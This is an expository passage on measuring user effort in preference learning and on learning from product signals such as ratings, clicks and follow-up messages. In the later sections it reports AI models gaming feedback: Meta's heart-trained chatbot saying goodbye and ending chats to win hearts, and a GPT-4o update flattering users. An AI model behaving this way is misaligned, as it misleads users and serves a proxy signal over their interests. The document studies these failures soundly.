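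NASA-TLX doesn't record duration, because its item on time measures how rushed people felt. Ruth might rate a calm hour of comparing drafts no higher than a calm five minutes. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews wider problems with measuring mental workload, and the HRI Scale Database rates the questionnaire at only 38% against its guidelines for developing such scales.

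Time spent is an incomplete measure of workload because a minute of hard thinking counts the same as a minute of waiting for a screen to load. Spending less time also isn't always a benefit. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people read answers faster after clarifying questions but accepted more errors.

Edit distance, which Gao and colleagues used to measure the user's effort in each round, counts changes to a text. If Ruth deletes a paragraph of 100 tokens with one keystroke, the distance is 100. If she spends five minutes looking up an invoice and then corrects one digit of the due date, the distance is about 1. Edit distance also can't measure the effort of comparing, rating or describing, because none of these changes a text, so it can't be used to decide between edits and questions.

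### Why robots supply most of the comparisons

Researchers need people to both demonstrate and answer questions to compare the burden of each. This comparison is of practical interest in robotics because a new robot arm has no archive of its owner's past movements, so somebody has to produce each demonstration by pushing the arm through the movement or steering it with a controller. Steering is hard for beginners because an arm with seven joints can move in more ways than they can easily control with a keyboard.

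The workload of demonstrating a task to a robot depends on the interface. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), people taught a robot either by guiding its arm by hand or by showing the movement with a virtual marker. Almost every kind of workload was significantly lower with the marker. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons also show that cognitive load and usability differ significantly between ways of teaching a machine.

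Ruth has already written the emails that would serve as demonstrations, so she only has to grant access and perhaps remove confidential messages. Even if the assistant needs a new sample, she has had years of practice at writing emails, whereas most people have never steered a robot arm.

Comparing drafts of text may be more work than comparing video clips. A pair of clips can last a few seconds, but reading two 150-word drafts takes over a minute at 240 words per minute. The GATE study measured the mental demand of answering questions and writing descriptions, but its participants did not supply examples.

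The physical effort that comparisons save in robotics therefore matters little for Ruth. Findings on how to choose and explain questions are more likely to apply to her.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations for a rough idea of what a person wants and comparisons for the details. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues later refined, it works like this:

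1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The system forms an initial belief about the reward. It assigns a probability to each possible set of weights on features such as distance from the goal and height above the table. Weights under which the demonstration scores well become more probable.
3. The system searches for the comparison that should reduce its remaining uncertainty most, after subtracting what the question costs the person.
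4. If even the best comparison isn't worth its cost, the system stops.
5. Otherwise the person picks an option, the system updates its belief with Bayes' rule, and it returns to step 3.

Steps 2 and 3 use these formulas:

initial belief(*w*) ∝ prior(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · Φ)

value(*Q*) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | *w*)] − cost(*Q*)

Here *w* is a set of weights and Φ is the sum of the demonstrations' features, so *w* · Φ is their total reward. Most experiments used a low β of 0.02 for demonstrations. In the second formula, H(answer) is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer, and E[H(answer | *w*)] is how unsure the person herself would be. Their difference is another way of writing the expected information gain, which OPEN also maximises.

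The second term keeps the system from asking questions that people can't answer. Suppose an assistant could ask Ruth to compare either of two pairs of drafts, and for each pair it predicts that she is equally likely to choose either draft. The drafts in the first pair are almost identical, so she can only guess, and the comparison yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the second pair, one draft is brisk and the other warm, and she would pick the kind she likes 95% of the time, so the comparison yields 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If a comparison must yield more than 0.3 bits to be worth making, the second is worth making once but not twice, because repeating it would yield only about 0.17 more bits.

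An older criterion, volume removal, considers only how unpredictable the answer is, so it would rate these two comparisons equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical options gets the highest possible score under this criterion, even though the system learns nothing from the answer.

They also prove that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the system can choose better questions once it has seen one. The proof assumes that the person will give demonstrations in any case, which fits Ruth's old emails well because they already exist. Ghosal and colleagues object that it may be better to start with comparisons when someone demonstrates unreliably.

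In simulations, DemPref was as accurate after one demonstration and ten comparisons as a method that used only comparisons was after 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task. But starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the robot arm, where Bıyık and colleagues consider good demonstrations much harder to give.

### What people thought of the combination

Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person tried two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because both systems reached similar accuracy with a simulated user. Many participants struggled to steer the arm with the keyboard.

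People judged the robot trained with the combined system significantly better at the task, and significantly more of them would choose that system for a similar task (p < 0.05 for both). But they didn't rate the system significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though it required four fewer demonstrations.

Several participants blamed the wait. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or about 11 minutes for 15. Palan and colleagues report that training the arm took about 30 minutes of a person's time. One participant also had trouble understanding the comparison questions.

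The study used volume removal to choose its questions, so better questions might have changed the result. In later tests with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 with the real arm, participants found questions chosen by information gain significantly easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal (p < 0.005). The wait shouldn't be a problem for writing tasks, because a language model can produce two short drafts in seconds, but Ruth would still have to read them.

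In several cases, the system that learned only from demonstrations also gave too much weight to how carefully participants had steered around the block. When the block was closer to the robot in a test, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. An assistant that has only seen Ruth write to one touchy client might similarly be so cautious that its invoice reminders don't mention the money.

### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

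A careless demonstration can distort DemPref's initial belief, and the method may then use up its first questions correcting the error. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this in *Asking Smarter Questions* by first checking which features the person paid attention to. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee, for example, may keep the mug upright every time but forget to keep it away from bystanders.

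Their system uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find features that the person neglected, and a language model to find those that don't matter for the task. It then adjusts its belief about each kind of feature:

- If the person demonstrated a feature well, the system keeps what it learned.
- If the person neglected a feature, the system discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
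- If a feature is irrelevant to the task, the system assumes its weight is close to zero.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the usual search for informative comparisons concentrates on them. The system can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

Ruth's emails might be consistent in tone but vary in length for no apparent reason. The assistant would keep its conclusions about tone, discard those about length, and show her two drafts that differ mainly in length.

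In simulations with ten initial demonstrations, the adjusted belief improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% over standard comparisons after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. But when the first step wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the system discarded good information and started with a less accurate belief.

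Twelve people then tested the method with a simulated robot carrying coffee. Each person tried it with an adjusted and an unadjusted belief, both with and without explanations, and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The adjusted belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and using both helped more than using either alone.

Explanations significantly reduced workload (p = 0.002), but adjusting the belief did not (p = 0.985). The system therefore learned more from better-chosen questions for the same user effort, and telling people what to look for made the questions easier to answer.

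Even so, participants showed no significant preference for explanations when they ranked the four versions. One "liked balancing the [features]" without guidance. Focusing on one feature for long can also make the results worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, guided answers helped at first, but the robot's behaviour then got worse because the answers didn't show how much that feature mattered relative to the others. If Ruth compares drafts only by length, the assistant won't learn how much warmth she would give up for a shorter email.

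The researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore doesn't show whether the system can identify the features people neglect when they demonstrate their own preferences.

### Comparing instead of demonstrating again

The system could instead ask for another demonstration. Merker and colleagues tested this in an earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. When the robot only asked for more demonstrations, the learned behaviour got slightly worse on average, and letting people watch the robot's mistakes first didn't help. The behaviour improved only when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Asking Ruth for "another email" may therefore achieve little unless the assistant also tells her what it is unsure about.

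In their October study, Merker and colleagues compared the workload of people who gave these guided demonstrations with that of people who answered comparisons with explanations.

| NASA-TLX score (0 to 100) | Comparisons | Guided demonstrations | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Average of all six items | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Average without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

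Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the overall score. Without it, the two methods scored nearly the same, so Merker and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in cognitive workload.

Such a difference may still exist. With only 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from about 9 points in favour of demonstrations to about 15 in favour of comparisons. The groups also came from separate studies with different tasks. One group moved a real arm through six demonstrations after some practice, while the other watched a simulated arm and made 20 comparisons.

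The last row is the most relevant to writing, since typing an email takes little physical effort for most people. That row gives no clear reason to prefer either method.

### Commenting, rating or comparing every pair

For people with little movement, physical effort matters a great deal. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects and conveyed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Everyone used three methods:

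| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free feedback | Said or typed what they thought of the robot's behaviour | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | Compared every possible pair of configurations | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 |

At that rate, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Free feedback scored better than comparisons on every NASA-TLX item. It took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but scored better on mental demand, physical demand and performance, and slightly worse on effort and frustration. The order on those last two items reversed when the researchers left out one of the ten participants, who had started the free feedback task exhausted from the comparisons.

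The comparison method was exhaustive and didn't select informative questions, so it was a weak baseline. Shankar and colleagues argue that even carefully selected comparisons would require too much of these users, but they didn't test any. Handa and colleagues' OPEN and Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization both learned something useful about real people from far fewer than 41 comparisons.

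The study also can't show which method captured people's preferences best. A language model turned the free-form feedback into rules for the robot, and participants largely agreed that the resulting settings suited them. But the researchers didn't test these rules against the results of the other two methods, partly because no participant had finished the comparisons.

Free feedback was like a written description, except that people were reacting to something they had just seen. They used between 4 and 226 words. Ruth might find it similarly easy to look at a draft and say "too stiff, and don't apologise for asking", and the assistant would learn more from that than from her choice between two drafts.

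The participants took about 44 seconds per comparison, roughly ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors, so counting comparisons is a poor way to measure burden unless we know what people are comparing.

Rating may be easier than comparing. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people taught simulated robots for 30 minutes by rating short clips as good or bad, and for another 30 minutes by comparing pairs of clips. They gave about 14.0 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding and more frustrating. The robots learned about as well or better from ratings.

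This result seems to contradict the common view that comparisons are easier than ratings, perhaps because people had to watch two clips for each comparison and only one for each rating, and because choosing between "good" and "bad" is simpler than picking a number from 1 to 10. Very similar clips were also slow to compare. Ruth could probably mark drafts as "would send" or "wouldn't send" faster than she could compare them in pairs, but the assistant wouldn't learn which of two acceptable drafts she prefers.

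### Whether richer answers take more effort

A system could also collect more information per comparison by asking for the reason. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with 36 people who compared pairs of imaginary mushrooms. The mushrooms differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Each person answered 30 questions of one type, with 12 people per type:

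- The first group only picked the better mushroom.
- The second group also picked the better option for each feature, such as the better colour.
- The third group did both and also described in words which features mattered.

The system treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If Ruth prefers a short, warm draft to a long, cool one and says this is because it is short, the system assumes she would also prefer a short, cool draft to a long, warm one, and adds this imaginary comparison to its data. With six features, one explained choice can produce many extra comparisons. The third group's answers led to the fastest learning.

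This inference is risky because people often omit things they care about from their descriptions. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that the person never cares about the feature.

The second group took longer than the first (p = 0.03), found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01). The third group showed no significant increase in any of these. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature.

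However, the third group had to do everything the second group did and also write descriptions, so it is hard to see why they would have had less trouble. With 12 people per group, the difference may simply reflect who was in each one. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike answering about every feature in turn than that explanations add no work. Participants also worked out their answers from scoring rules the researchers had given them, and explaining a rule you have just applied is probably easier than explaining your own taste.

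### Whether burden depends on the number of questions or their worth

Most estimates of burden count questions, which treats a helpful question and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead assign each conversation with an AI agent a cost for the user's attention:

attention cost = Σ [1 + reading effort + avoidability]

The sum runs over the agent's questions. Reading effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1, and a language model scores both. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could look up the answer, the task doesn't need it, or the user can't supply it. A question with a reading effort of 0.2 would add 1.3 to the sum if its avoidability were 0.1, and 2.1 if its avoidability were 0.9.

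To check this measure, two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. In half the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring overall in 75.0% of cases. Avoidability scores alone predicted their judgements almost as well (73.6%), while question length did barely better than chance (56.7%).

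In the other half, the numbers of questions differed. The annotators nearly always considered the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more of them (90.8%), but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions and their worth both seem to matter, and a count alone misses much of what makes a conversation tiring. These percentages can't show which matters more, because Zhang and colleagues chose the equal-count pairs to differ clearly in burden. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, and a pointless question may be more or less irritating to the person who has to answer it.

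Zhang and colleagues then gave agents an interruption budget, a hard limit on the number of questions per task. They tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Total reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
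| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes question limits look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. The last column counts only the reward that questions added, and a limit of one question lost half of that gain. The best limit also depends on how well a model asks questions. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, three of the eight models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

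Instructing agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. A more effective addition to the budget was a review step, in which the agent checked each question against a record of what the user had already told it. This reduced the demand by another 13% with little loss of reward, removing 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable ones. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike.

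Asking too little can be the bigger problem, though. In the shopping tasks, users had about seven requirements they didn't mention at first, and even agents without a limit found only 31% of them. The review step sometimes made this worse, because the agent mistook options listed on a product page for the user's requests. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ruth by treating a phrase from its own draft as her preference and never asking about it.

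Whether an assistant needs to ask a question depends on what it can already see. An assistant that can't read Ruth's emails has good reason to ask how she signs off, but one that can read her sent folder should check there and ask only about things the folder doesn't show, such as whether she wishes her emails were warmer.

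## Evidence from products in use: clicks, edits and ratings

Ruth's sent folder is only one of the records software can learn from without asking her anything. Products log which links people click, how long they watch a video, whether they accept or rewrite a suggested draft, and what they complain about in their next message. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

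Products also ask people for star ratings, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, survey answers and custom instructions, which a user writes once to tell an assistant how to behave in every conversation. All of this comes from real people doing things they care about, unlike data from simulated users or assigned tasks. But very few people rate anything, and logged behaviour can have many causes.

### How few people rate anything

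*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. The developers could give every reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but did so for only about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies get one. At these rates, someone who wrote 5,000 emails a year with an assistant would give about 30 thumbs ratings or 5 hearts.

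People give ratings far more often when a study asks for them. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have little reason to interrupt their work to rate a reply.

The few ratings that products get aren't a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that people may mostly rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. Suppose people love 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 answers, find 8,000 acceptable and dislike 1,000. If they give a thumbs-up to 2% of the answers they love and 0.1% of the acceptable ones, and a thumbs-down to 4% of those they dislike, the company gets 28 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. About 59% of the ratings are negative, although people disliked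 only 10% of the answers.

The topics people rate are also unrepresentative. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give them at the end of a conversation. A high rating doesn't mean a conversation was good for the person. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations that could undermine users' own judgement got more thumbs-up than the baseline.

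### Why a click is weak evidence

Clicks are much more common than ratings, but they depend on what the product showed. If Ruth picks one of two suggested replies, she may dislike both and only be choosing the better one.

They also depend on position. A common model of clicks on a list is

P(click) = P(she looks at the item) × P(she picks it once she has looked)

Suppose an assistant lists four openings for an email. Ruth always looks at the first but reaches the fourth only 30% of the time. She picks the first 20% of the times she looks at it, and the fourth 50%. Overall, she clicks the first 20% of the time and the fourth 15%, so the one she likes less gets more clicks. An assistant that ranks openings by clicks would keep that one at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks. Shuffling the order at random would let the assistant estimate the effect of position and correct for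 it.

A missing click doesn't mean dislike. By the same numbers, Ruth doesn't click the fourth opening in 85 cases out of 100, but in 70 of those she never saw it. Products often have to treat a missing response as a negative answer anyway. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts by labelling replies that received a heart as 1 and all others as 0, though people presumably liked many of the replies they didn't react to.

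People also click on impulse. Ruth may tap "Sounds great!" under a client's email because it's quick, and later wish she had written something warmer. Shuffling the suggestions wouldn't reveal this, because the log would record the same tap whether or not she had thought about it.

### How more use can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, present a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it to be kind, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

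Suppose Ruth opens a feed of short design videos. Each one costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. While she is interested, a video is worth *v* to her on average. After each video there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. Otherwise she has had enough, and any further videos are worth nothing to her. But each video also has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to watch the next one, and then she carries on without deciding to. She can leave only after a video that doesn't trigger the impulse. On average:

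videos watched = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net satisfaction = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the videos Ruth wanted to watch, and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. Ruth knows what she is like, so she doesn't open the feed if she expects negative net satisfaction. The table shows the results for *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

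| Chance of an impulse (*p*) | Videos watched | Net satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would cost her 4) |

A platform can't tell from the length of Ruth's sessions whether its videos have become better or more compulsive. When it makes them more compulsive, her sessions grow from five videos to nine, which looks like success until she abruptly quits. Her sessions would also grow, to eight videos, if better videos held her interest for longer (*q* = 0.875 and *p* = 0), but her satisfaction would then be 8 instead of 2.

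More use isn't always bad in this model, because compulsive content can also be better content. Suppose that *v* rises steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Ruth's satisfaction then peaks at about 6.5, with sessions of about six videos. Longer sessions indicate higher satisfaction up to that point and lower satisfaction after it. A platform that maximised session length would end up with sessions of more than 14 videos and a satisfaction of zero.

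Kleinberg and colleagues assume that Ruth's considered preferences are her real ones and that her impulses only interfere with them. They don't measure how often impulses interfere with considered preferences on actual platforms.

### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured how well one engagement-based ranking matched people's considered preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the algorithm from the person's choice of whom to follow.

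Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported what emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also answered questions about its leaning and hostility. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
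|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Political partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

People said they wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

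The researchers then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the person's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. The drop in hostility came mainly from leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Giving people what they say they want may therefore show them fewer opposing views. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility reduced hostility without this side effect.

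The study ranked only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other political side. The participants were also younger than the Twitter users in a national survey, and a larger share were Democrats.

Ruth's stated preferences could have a similar downside. If she tells her assistant never to question her prices, it will comply, and she may miss a warning she would have been glad to get.

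### What a follow-up message reveals

People often tell a chatbot what was wrong with its last reply without being asked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, people tried again and added feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Only 1.25% contained praise.

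In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found an emotional reaction in about 8% of turns (7% negative and 1% positive). That is more than 13 times the number of turns with a thumbs rating. The share is lower than in WildChat, probably because they looked for emotion, which leaves out unemotional feedback such as "make it shorter".

Software makes many mistakes when it looks for feedback in users' messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, then tested GPT-4o-mini on the same task. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

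A follow-up also doesn't have to mean the person was dissatisfied. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that it may take the task a step further, or that the person's goal may have changed. If Ruth writes "now add the payment terms", she may have been happy with the draft. Praise can mislead as well. In one of the two collections Liu and colleagues studied, many prompts that led to praise came from people trying to get the model to do something harmful, who encouraged it when it complied.

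### When follow-ups help training

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on follow-ups without first sorting them into praise and complaints. After the person replies, the method shows the model that reply and calculates how probable each word of its previous answer would have been if it had known the reply in advance. Each word gets the score

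score = log [P(word | request and follow-up) / P(word | request)]

Training makes words with a positive score more likely and words with a negative score less likely. Suppose the assistant opens an email to Ruth's client with "Hey", and she replies, "Rewrite this in a formal tone." If her reply lowers the probability of "Hey" from 40% to 5%, its score is log(0.05 / 0.40) = −2.1, and the model becomes less likely to open such emails with "Hey". If she asks an unrelated question instead, the probability barely changes, so the score is close to zero and training has almost no effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in their examples.

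In one study, researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations from a subset of WildChat that others had selected for signs of feedback. The largest model's win rate on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it rose only to 50.7%, and the model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

Learning about individuals was tested only on simulated users. After 50 interactions, the model's answers beat the untrained model's in over 85% of comparisons, and it adapted quickly when the user's preferences flipped. But the model that simulated the user also judged the answers, and it may react much more consistently than a person would.

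Jin and colleagues instead have a model rewrite each criticised reply using the person's feedback, then train it to prefer the rewrite. A separate reward model filters out poor requests and rewrites that score worse than the original. On a test based on real users' histories, training improved the results by 23.4 points with this filter and by only 2.5 points without it.

However, much of this improvement may not come from the feedback itself. The untrained model beat ChatGPT's original replies 32.5% of the time on that test. This rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites based on the feedback, and to 46.3% after training on new replies written without seeing the feedback. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but they judged replies to turns sampled from other people's conversations.

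### When follow-ups mislead

Liu and colleagues got mixed results. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests from WildChat, then trained smaller models on those answers. The table shows how one of the smaller models, Vicuna-7B, scored on a test of short questions and a test of longer, more complex requests.

| Training data | Short questions | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|
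| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the content of the complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on complex ones, where it was worse than no training. One possible reason is that the complex requests already stated precisely what the person wanted, and a model trained to infer unstated preferences may follow such instructions less closely. If Ruth's assistant learns from her complaints that she likes short emails, it might leave clauses out of a contract summary even though she asked for all of them.

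*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents trained with simulated users. Learning from users' reactions improved average performance across nine types of task. The gains were concentrated in telecom support, where reactions contained a lot of feedback, and performance on some other types of task got worse.

People can also deliberately teach a model to behave badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a harmless correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

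### What happens when a company trains on ratings

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to get more hearts from users. Their reward model predicted the chance that a reply would receive a heart, and they combined this prediction with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to the normal chatbot or to one of two new versions, one that gave the heart prediction a low weight and one that gave it a high weight.

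| | Normal | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, probably because people gave hearts at the end of conversations they had enjoyed, rather than because the goodbye itself pleased them. The high-weight version sometimes ended conversations for no reason and said goodbye again after every message.

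The 28% increase was only from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. It shows what pleased the few people who give hearts, but is weak evidence of what pleased everyone else.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

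OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new model in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". None of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests measured flattery.

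An assistant that learns from Ruth's own ratings could go wrong in the same way. If she gives a thumbs-up whenever it praises her draft, it will probably praise her next draft too, even if that draft is likely to annoy the client.

### Memory and instructions in current assistants

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all keep information about a person from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has two settings for this, according to a Chinese copy of OpenAI's help page on Sina, *“引用已保存的记忆”如何工作?* (2026). "Saved memories" are details that the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a diet. "Chat history" lets it also use other information it picks up from past conversations. For example, if someone once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask about lunch.

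Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. ChatGPT had created most of them without being asked, and many contained personal or psychological information. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new memory system that also updates old memories over time (Gangwar, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026). That could help if Ruth's taste changes, but the profile she checked last month may not be the one in use today.

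Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and delete things from it. But the summary may not include everything ChatGPT remembers from past chats (Komando, 2026, *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you*). Ruth can't delete an inference she can't see, though she can contradict it in her custom instructions if she notices its effects.

ChatGPT now offers two kinds of temporary chat, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026). The default kind ignores saved memories and custom instructions. The other uses both but creates no new memories while the chat remains temporary. Ruth could make the same request in each and compare the drafts to see the combined effect of her memories and custom instructions. To see the effect of her memories alone, she could paste her custom instructions into the default chat.

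Remembered information can affect answers that don't need it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without a user profile and memories of earlier conversations. With this information, the models mentioned irrelevant personal details more often, suggested a narrower range of options and agreed with the user too readily. On average, the scores for these three problems worsened by 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, respectively. Many of the test questions didn't require personal information, so the results show how memory can do harm but not how often it does so in everyday use.

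### What observation without random assignment can't show

On Meta's chatbot, people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of returning, which is about the difference between 40% and 42% of people returning. This doesn't show that better replies make people come back, because people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever the replies are like. Han and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how many messages people sent on the first day, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured enthusiasm.

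Nam and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation between the tone of developers' messages and whether they used the assistant again in the following weeks (r = 0.15). They note that this correlation doesn't show that bad replies drove anyone away. A developer with a difficult project might be both more irritable and more likely to switch tools.

The same problem arises with edits. Suppose the assistant drafts Ruth's emails, and she changes 10 words in each easy one and 50 in each hard one. If half are hard, she changes 30 words per email on average. If she gets tired of fixing the hard ones and writes them herself, the average falls to 10, even though the assistant hasn't learned anything. It would also fall if she became less careful or got used to the assistant's style.

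Random assignment can separate these explanations. The assistant could use what it has learned about her for a random half of her emails and ignore it for the rest. Her moods and the kinds of emails would then be similar in both halves, so a consistent difference in editing would come from the learned profile. But if she edits the personalized drafts less, she may only be reading them less carefully.

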